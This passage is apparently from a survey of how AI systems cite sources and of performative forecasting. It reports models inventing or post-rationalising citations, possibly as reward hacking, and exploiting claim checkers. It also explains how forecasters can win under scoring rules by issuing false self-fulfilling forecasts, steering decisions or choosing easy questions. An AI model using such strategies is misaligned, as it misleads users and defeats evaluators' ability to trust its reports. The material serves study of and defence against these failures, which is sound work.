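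Some systems write the answer first and look for sources afterwards. The search may return a page that is on the right topic but lacks the specific fact. Even a page that fully supports the answer doesn't show where the answer came from, because the system retrieved it only after writing the answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) therefore call such citations unfaithful by design.

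Early systems relied on people to judge the citations. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) was a version of GPT-3 that browsed the web with text commands and collected quotes to cite. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) backed each answer with a word-for-word quote from a web page, and could decline to answer when its confidence was low. Both companies trained their models on people's preferences between answers. ALCE (2023), a benchmark from Princeton University, replaced the human judges with a program that tests whether the cited passages imply each sentence, which made large comparisons practical.

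### Citation recall and precision

ALCE and most later benchmarks report citation recall, the share of statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that contribute support. The table shows the scores for a three-sentence answer about Hartvig.

| Sentence | Sources cited | Fully supported? | Citations that contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena Hartvig was a Danish engineer. | Encyclopaedia (gives both facts) | Yes | 1 of 1 |
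| She designed the Norholm Bridge, which opened in 1958. | Encyclopaedia (names the designer), newspaper (reports the opening), tourist brochure (mentions neither) | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| It carried 9,000 vehicles a day in its first year. | Newspaper (gives no traffic figures) | No | 0 of 1 |

Two of the three sentences have full support, so recall is 67%. Three of the five citations contribute, so precision is 60%.

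Removing the citation from the last sentence would raise precision to 75% and leave recall unchanged, without helping the reader. Deleting the whole sentence would raise precision by the same amount and bring recall to 100%. A system can therefore improve its citation scores by saying less, as it can with factual precision. The scores also measure whether the cited sources support the claims, not whether the claims are true.

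### Invented sources

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested references that models wrote from memory. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. They collected 24,518 responses in April and July 2026, then searched four bibliographic indexes for every title.

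In 55% of the responses, the model named a paper that does not appear in any index. The rate ranged from 10% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 98% for the small model Ministral 3B. But Opus 4.8 declined 52% of the prompts, and 21% of the references it gave were invented. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined, and 13% of its references were invented. At most 38% of Opus 4.8's responses named a real paper, compared with at least 77% of Sonnet 4.5's. Opus 4.8's low overall rate therefore came from declining often rather than from knowing the literature better. Declining may still have been justified, because 50 of the passages had originally contained an invented reference, so there was no real paper to find.

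Among references with a real title and a matching identifier, only 52% had the right authors. In the rest, the first author was typically correct and the coauthors were invented. Topaz and colleagues did not check whether the real papers supported the passages that cited them.

Some invented references reach the courts. Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It held 712 in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By November 2026 it held more than 2,000, Hicks reports. Over 800 of those involved licensed lawyers, and most of the rest involved people representing themselves. These counts can't show how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many filings used AI, and judges may now be looking harder for fake cases.

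Scientific papers allow a better estimate, because researchers can search entire archives. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. Some references were untraceable even before language models, because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the increase over the rate before ChatGPT. They estimate that the four archives gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued. By August, the rate was 0.21% on the biology archive bioRxiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which mostly holds social science.

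Moderators and journals catch few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of those submitted to the preprint archive arXiv get past its moderators. They also checked the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had untraceable references, and found that 85% of the invented references remained.

An audit in *The Lancet*, also led by Topaz, found a much lower rate of about 0.004%, or 4,046 likely fakes among 97.1 million references, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central, the archive that the *Lancet* audit searched, was 0.27% in August 2025. The periods differ, but the method probably matters more. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) notes that the *Lancet* audit verified references that had a DOI or PubMed number. The audit would miss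 invented references that had neither. Alternatively, Zhao and colleagues' figure may include other kinds of untraceable reference that have become more common since 2022.

Both audits found a steep rise. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that in the *Lancet* data, one paper in 2,828 had an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

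### Real sources that don't support the claim

Language models with search tools rarely invent citations, and their main problem is citing real papers for claims those papers don't support. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited 4,863 citations that AI agents gave in answers to open biomedical research questions. It found that 0.7% of the identifiers were invented, while 15.9% of the real citations pointed to a paper that didn't support the claim. That is roughly 740 wrong papers and 35 invented ones, so an audit that checked only whether sources exist would have missed about 95% of the bad citations.

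In *Cited but Not Verified* (May 2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues found a larger gap in deep-research agents, which search the web many times and write a long report with citations. They tested 14 models on questions from a set of 130. A program extracted each cited sentence and opened the link, then a language model judged whether the page was on the same topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table shows the results for four of the models.

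| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who only glances at the linked page would usually be satisfied, because it is on the right topic.

Some design choices probably make the last column too low. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the model may not have meant it to cover. When the judge was uncertain, it counted the fact as unsupported. The published success rates fit 30 questions per model better than 130, so small gaps between models may be due to chance.

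Models' citations were less likely to support their claims when the models could search more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the claim fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked and led to pages on the right topic. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine many pages. Longer research may also lead to more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

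Other audits report quite different levels. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reviews several of them. In DRBench, a set of 100 research tasks from 2025, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In DRACO, a set of 100 tasks based on real use of the search company Perplexity, the best system reached only 65% for citation quality. The audits use different tasks and give their judges different instructions, so their percentages can't be compared.

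An unsupported sentence may still be true, because the system may have had the evidence but failed to cite it correctly. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan et al., 2026) traced errors through deep-research systems in which several models pass notes to each other. In one system, AI-Q, 85% of the errors in final reports arose in the model that coordinates the others. About 31% of those errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as using a source without citing it.

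In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published a test of eight AI search products that the public uses. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from every article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link, for a total of 1,600 queries (Search Engine Land). More than 60% of the answers were wrong (Fortune, 2025). The test measures whether a tool can find the source of a given quotation, which is a narrower skill than supporting an answer.

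In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered ordinary news questions. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20%, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. The figures are a poor guide to current error rates because broadcasters compete with these products for audiences and the products have changed since.

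Legal research tools also retrieve real documents before answering. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools.

### Support and reliance

A cited passage can support a sentence without being its source. If a model has learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, it can write that sentence without using the retrieved passages and then cite any passage that agrees. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. They call a citation faithful only if the source supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

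A reader who wants to know whether one sentence is true only needs the cited source to support it. Whether the model relied on the source matters more when the reader can't easily judge the source, as with a long medical paper, and trusts the answer because the model seems to have drawn on it. If the model answered from memory, the reader can't use the paper's quality to judge how the model reached its answer.

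Wallat and colleagues tested whether models rely on the passages they cite. They added a short phrase from a model's answer to an irrelevant passage and asked the question again. The original source was usually still available, so a model that had relied on it should have kept citing it. Command R+, which Cohere built for answering with citations, cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, and in 57% when it was one that the search had returned and the model had ignored.

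*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B and added a control. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead.

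On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9% to 15% of citations followed the planted words. On a set based on other web pages, only 3% did. The control, which ran the same test without the planted words, mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model had cited all of these before planting, so the fact that it cited them somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time after planting doesn't show that it followed the planted words. Wallat and colleagues' result for such passages, 55%, had no control, so it is hard to interpret.

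Some switches may also occur because a model is following an instruction to answer from the passages, since the passage does contain the words of the claim after planting. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this was the case.

### Rewarding supported citations

Training a model to answer correctly doesn't seem to improve its citations. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, mainly with rewards for correct final answers. None followed the planted words detectably less often than the original model, and one followed them 3 percentage points more often on one set of questions. The test would probably have detected a change of 7 points, but it could have missed a smaller improvement. The agents also had to work from fixed passages, although they had been trained to search.

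Developers can reward the citations directly. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a reward for deep-research agents that splits an answer into claims and has a language model compare each one with the passages it cites. A claim scores 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for no support. A claim without a citation also scores 1 if that model decides it doesn't need one. The reward combines this recall score with precision and the share of citations that point to a passage the agent retrieved.

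Such a reward can favour safe statements. "Bridges are important to the towns they serve" needs no citation, so it could earn as much recall as a well-researched finding. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a similar reward, and its instructions to the judge describe a fully supported statement and its source as "almost identical". Suppose one source reports that the Norholm Bridge opened in 1958 and another that it closed in 1998. The sentence "The bridge was open for 40 years" follows from the two but resembles neither. A judge that took the instructions literally would score an answer higher if it copied both dates and left the subtraction to the reader.

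Copied sentences can also be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the advertising slogan as evidence. The citation was real and supported the answer.

Training therefore needs to combine a citation reward with a measure of the answer itself. *DR Tulu* and *DEEPRUBRIC* also score answers against rubrics, lists of what a good answer should contain, so a model gains less from empty statements. *FineRef* (2026) rewards citation quality and answer quality together, and gives extra reward when the model corrects its first attempt. Khan and Bhuyan propose adding the planting test to training and penalising a model whenever its citation follows the planted words, which would reward reliance as well as support.

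If citation recall rises after training, the model may have become better at research, or it may only have learned to write sentences that are easy to support. An evaluator can tell which by grading the same answers against known correct ones and counting the useful claims before and after training. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, described earlier, did something similar for a reward based on retrieved documents.

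Training rewards may also cause models to invent citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that raters who don't open a citation can't tell whether it is real. If such raters prefer answers with citations, training on their preferences could teach a model to invent them. The usual explanation is that the model doesn't know a suitable reference. To compare these explanations, the study measures how often the same models invent citations after each stage of training, and it includes questions that have no correct source. If models invented more citations after training on preferences, ignorance alone would be a poor explanation, since that stage is unlikely to make a model forget real papers.

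### Whether readers open citations

Most readers behave much like those raters. In a user study of several chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that participants seldom looked at the references. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, where participants hovered over about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 even for systems with less accurate references. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) discusses a survey in which only one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links.

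Citations increase trust even when nobody reads them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. People trusted cited answers more, even when the citations were random, but those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have revealed problems, but people who already doubted an answer may also have been more likely to check the citations.

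Paying more attention to an answer doesn't necessarily make readers more wary of bad citations. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a large experiment, participants spent more time on their first answer when it came with references. Invalid links made no significant difference to how much they trusted that answer or the ones that followed, although the researchers had expected them to notice that some links were invalid.

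## Predictions that change what they predict

People who trust a forecast without checking it may act on it, and their actions can change whether it comes true. For example, a widely read forecast that a bank will fail can lead customers to withdraw their money and so cause the failure.

The proof that honest forecasts get the best expected score under a proper scoring rule assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) notes that John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in a 1956 paper.

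Predictions can change behaviour even when they are arbitrary. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which 201 people chose five times between taking one box and taking two, after hearing that an AI had predicted their choice. The researchers had fixed the predictions in advance, and people who kept receiving one prediction came to choose differently from those who kept receiving the other. The effect can also be useful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that Gordon Moore called his forecast about computer chips "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies used it as a shared target.

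### When the best-scoring report is false

Suppose that when a model reports a probability *q*, the event's chance becomes 0.3 + 0.5*q*. A report is self-consistent if it still matches the event's chance after people have seen it. The only self-consistent report here is 60%, the solution to *q* = 0.3 + 0.5*q*.

The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is

(0.3 + 0.5*q*)(1 − *q*)² + (0.7 − 0.5*q*)*q*² = 0.3 − 0.1*q*.

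The score keeps improving as the reported probability rises, so the best report is 100%, even though the event then has only an 80% chance of happening. The table splits the score into the event's own uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*), and the penalty for misreporting, (*q* − *p*)², where *p* is the event's chance and *q* is the reported probability.

| Report | Event's chance | Uncertainty | Penalty for misreporting | Expected Brier score |
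|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Reporting 100% instead of 60% raises the penalty by 0.04 because the report is less accurate, but lowers it by 0.08 because the event becomes easier to predict. The problem is milder under the log score. The report that scores best is about 82%, and the event's chance is then 71%.

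Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which a newspaper's AI predicts a bank run. A forecast of *q* makes the chance of a run

*q* − 1.5(*q* − 0.1)(*q* − 0.6)(*q* − 0.9).

Three reports are self-consistent: 10%, 60% and 90%. The reports of 10% and 90% have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, so the score gives no reason to prefer 10%, even though the bank would probably survive that report. Announcing that a run is certain gets the best expected score, 0.054, because the announcement makes the chance of a run 94.6%.

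An evaluator could easily miss this, because a model that reports 90% for many such banks is perfectly calibrated if nine in ten suffer a run. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a predictor can shape events while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the outcomes.

### How far the report can be from the truth

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two standards for a forecast that affects its outcome. A forecast is performatively optimal if it has the best expected score when its effect on the outcome is included. It is performatively stable if it is the best forecast for the outcomes it causes, so retraining on those outcomes would not change it. In the first example, 100% is optimal and 60% is stable.

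A developer can reach the stable forecast by repeatedly retraining the model on the outcomes. If the model starts by predicting 90%, the event's chance is 75%, so the retrained model predicts 75%. The chance then falls to 67.5%, and each round halves the remaining distance to 60%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the loss (the measure of error) is smooth and strongly convex, as squared error is, and if outcomes don't respond too strongly to the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

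Even when retraining settles on a forecast, that forecast may be bad. In the bank example, retraining ends at 10% if it starts from 55% and at 90% if it starts from 65%. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where methods that look for a stable forecast converge on the worst-scoring one.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper score sometimes gives a false report the best expected result, even when only one report is self-consistent. Under fairly mild assumptions about how influence varies between situations, the best-scoring report is almost never self-consistent unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. The first example shows why, since moving the report from 60% to 61% worsens the expected score by only 0.000025 through lower accuracy but improves it by about 0.001 through lower uncertainty.

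They also limit how large the error can be. For the Brier score on a yes-or-no question, the gap between the best-scoring report *q* and the event's resulting chance is at most

*L* × |*q* − 0.5|,

where *L* is the largest change in the event's chance per unit change in the forecast. If a ten-point change in the forecast moves the chance by at most one point, *L* is 0.1 and the error is at most five points. In the first example *L* is 0.5, so the limit is 25 points and the actual error is 20. When *L* is below 1, the best report is also within *L*/(1 − *L*) × |*q* − 0.5| of the self-consistent one. Both limits require the event's chance to vary smoothly with the forecast.

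These results suggest that the problem is negligible for a tournament forecast that few people read, but serious for one that a central bank or a large share of investors will act on.

Some forecasts make themselves less likely to come true. If a forecast of *q* gives an event a chance of 0.9 − 0.5*q*, the self-consistent report is again 60%, but a slightly hedged report of 57.5% scores best, although the event's chance is then about 61%. Sometimes no forecast can be correct. In a simplified example from Boeken and colleagues, officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid cases is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the cases, and without it they always occur, so any forecast above 50% is followed by few cases and any other forecast is followed by many. Reporting exactly 50% gives the best Brier score.

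### Scoring only forecasts that nobody saw

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose rewarding an AI only for answers that nobody reads. The system hides a small, random share of the answers, and a program scores them once the outcomes are known. People can read the other answers, but these earn nothing. A hidden answer can't affect the event it predicts, so an ordinary proper score again rewards honesty.

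The main drawback is that the AI learns to predict what would happen if nobody read its forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was published, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 with the forecast hidden, the trained network predicts 6, but publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

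Hiding answers also slows training. If the system hides 1% of them, it needs 500,000 questions to get 5,000 scored ones. For some questions, hiding the answer also means that people must act without advice. To score a hidden forecast about whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to give patients the treatment without having read the forecast.

Evaluators could instead seal forecasts until the outcomes are known, but then nobody could use them. Training on past events is also safe, because no forecast can change what has already happened. However, Hudson (2024) warns in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a model trained only on history might behave differently once it is in use and can influence outcomes.

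### Forecasts for each possible decision

If a forecast matters only because of what people do in response, the forecaster can give a separate probability of the outcome under each response. In the Covid example, "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever officials decide.

But this gives the forecaster a new way to improve its score. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. Suppose a charity will fund whichever of two projects has the higher forecast chance of success. Project A's true chance is 50% and project B's is 25%. An honest forecaster gets A funded and expects a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who falsely reports 20% for A gets B funded instead, so the false forecast is never tested and the expected score is about 0.19.

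Hudson proposes scoring two forecasters against each other, so that each receives its own score minus the other's. Making the decision more predictable then improves both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains from it. Suppose one forecaster reports 20% for project A and the other honestly reports 50%. If the charity believes the more favourable forecast for each project, it funds A, and the honest forecaster wins by 0.09 on average.

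Hudson proved that, among scoring rules that don't build in a preference for particular outcomes, only this kind of competition can reliably lead to the best decision. The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. A decision maker may also struggle to keep believing the more optimistic forecast when the two forecasts conflict.

In a simulation with eight possible actions, Hudson trained small forecasting models on an ordinary score, using training that accounted for their influence on the decision. The models learned to steer the decision maker towards predictable actions. Their forecasts for the chosen action were very accurate, but their forecasts across all actions got worse, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Competitive training prevented this steering and reduced it in models that had already learned it.

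GRPO, the training method described earlier, has a similar safeguard if it scores all the forecasts in a group against the same outcome. An event that is easier to predict then improves every forecast's score, and subtracting the group's average removes most of the benefit. There is no such safeguard if developers keep whichever model version has scored best in live use, because a version that makes events more predictable would have an advantage.

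Other remedies have different costs:

| Remedy | Cost or limit |
|---|---|
| Use a special proper score that keeps the error small on yes-or-no questions | Accuracy matters vastly more at some probabilities than at others, and no such score exists for three or more outcomes |
| Choose randomly among all possible actions | The decision maker must sometimes take very bad actions |
| Pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out | Somebody must put a value on every outcome |
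| Subtract the event's estimated uncertainty from the score | The evaluator needs at least two outcomes under the same forecast and conditions |

In the first example, the last remedy, from Boeken and colleagues, would leave a penalty of 0.04 for reporting 100% and none for reporting 60%. It could work for a repeated event such as daily traffic but not for a single bank run. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also describes a simple class of scores that, in a model with audits, discourages manipulation.

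### Choosing what to be scored on

A forecaster can also get a good score without influencing anything, by choosing easy questions. Suppose a model gives calibrated forecasts of 95% on five questions and 60% on another five. Its expected Brier score is 0.144 if it answers all ten and 0.048 if it answers only the first five. A proper score can't prevent this, because every forecast is honest in both cases.

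Counting each skipped question as a 50% forecast, as Afifi and colleagues did, removes the advantage of skipping. The model that skips the harder five then scores 0.149, slightly worse than if it had answered them. This works only if someone else chose the questions, because a model that writes its own predictions can still fill the list with near-certainties.

The combined reward for correctness and calibration described earlier has the same weakness. If the model can choose the question as well as the answer, it scores highest by choosing a question with an obvious answer. An evaluator can set the questions in a forecasting test, but in ordinary prose the model always decides which claims to make.

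### Influencing whoever decides

Honest mistakes in resolving a question can favour one forecaster by chance, but a forecaster who can influence the resolver, or the resolver's source, can get a good score whatever happens. Prediction markets show how strong the incentive to influence resolution can be when money is at stake.

In November 2025, Polymarket used a map from the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, to settle a bet on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian city of Myrnohrad by the middle of the month. 404 Media reported that somebody edited the map to show a Russian advance that had not happened, and that the advance disappeared from the map after the bet resolved. Some bettors stood to profit by up to 33,000%, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, which adds that the institute disavowed the edit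 and removed the employee. These reports don't establish that the edit was meant to affect the bet.

The Institute for the Study of War now marks the map to show when edits are under way and when they are final. A question would have been safer if it had named the final version as its source or required a second source to agree.

Bettors can also pressure the person whose report affects a bet. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, Fabian describes how bettors threatened to kill him if he did not rewrite a news report. He had reported that an Iranian missile hit open ground near Jerusalem, and a bet on whether a missile would strike Israel on 10 March 2026 depended on his report. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one message gave him 90 minutes to "update the lie". Fabian had not known about the bet when he wrote the report.

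Unclear wording gives people more room to argue for the outcome they want. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) reports a dispute over whether an interim agreement counted as the "permanent" peace the contract required. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's resolution process is itself open to manipulation.

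### Whether language models do these things

In experiments, language models have committed selectively after training. The KnowRL model refused to answer some questions, and Wang and colleagues' models gave short answers. Both cases concern claims in answers, not the choice of forecasting questions.

The Polymarket disputes all involve people, so they provide no evidence about models. Models trained on a claim checker have learned to exploit its weaknesses by making true but irrelevant statements, but that is different from altering the checker's sources or pressuring a person.

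No published experiment appears to have shown a language model making a false forecast to change the outcome and improve its score. The evidence so far comes from proofs, calculations and small neural networks in simulated settings.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a test for whether a model steers people towards results that are easy to predict. The researcher asks the model which experiment people will run next and what the result will be, telling it in one version that people will try to do whatever it predicts and in the other that they will ignore its answer. If the model predicts simpler experiments only in the first version, it may be steering them. It might also just be recommending experiments that are easy to carry out, so the test would need options that are equally practical but differ in how predictable their results are.
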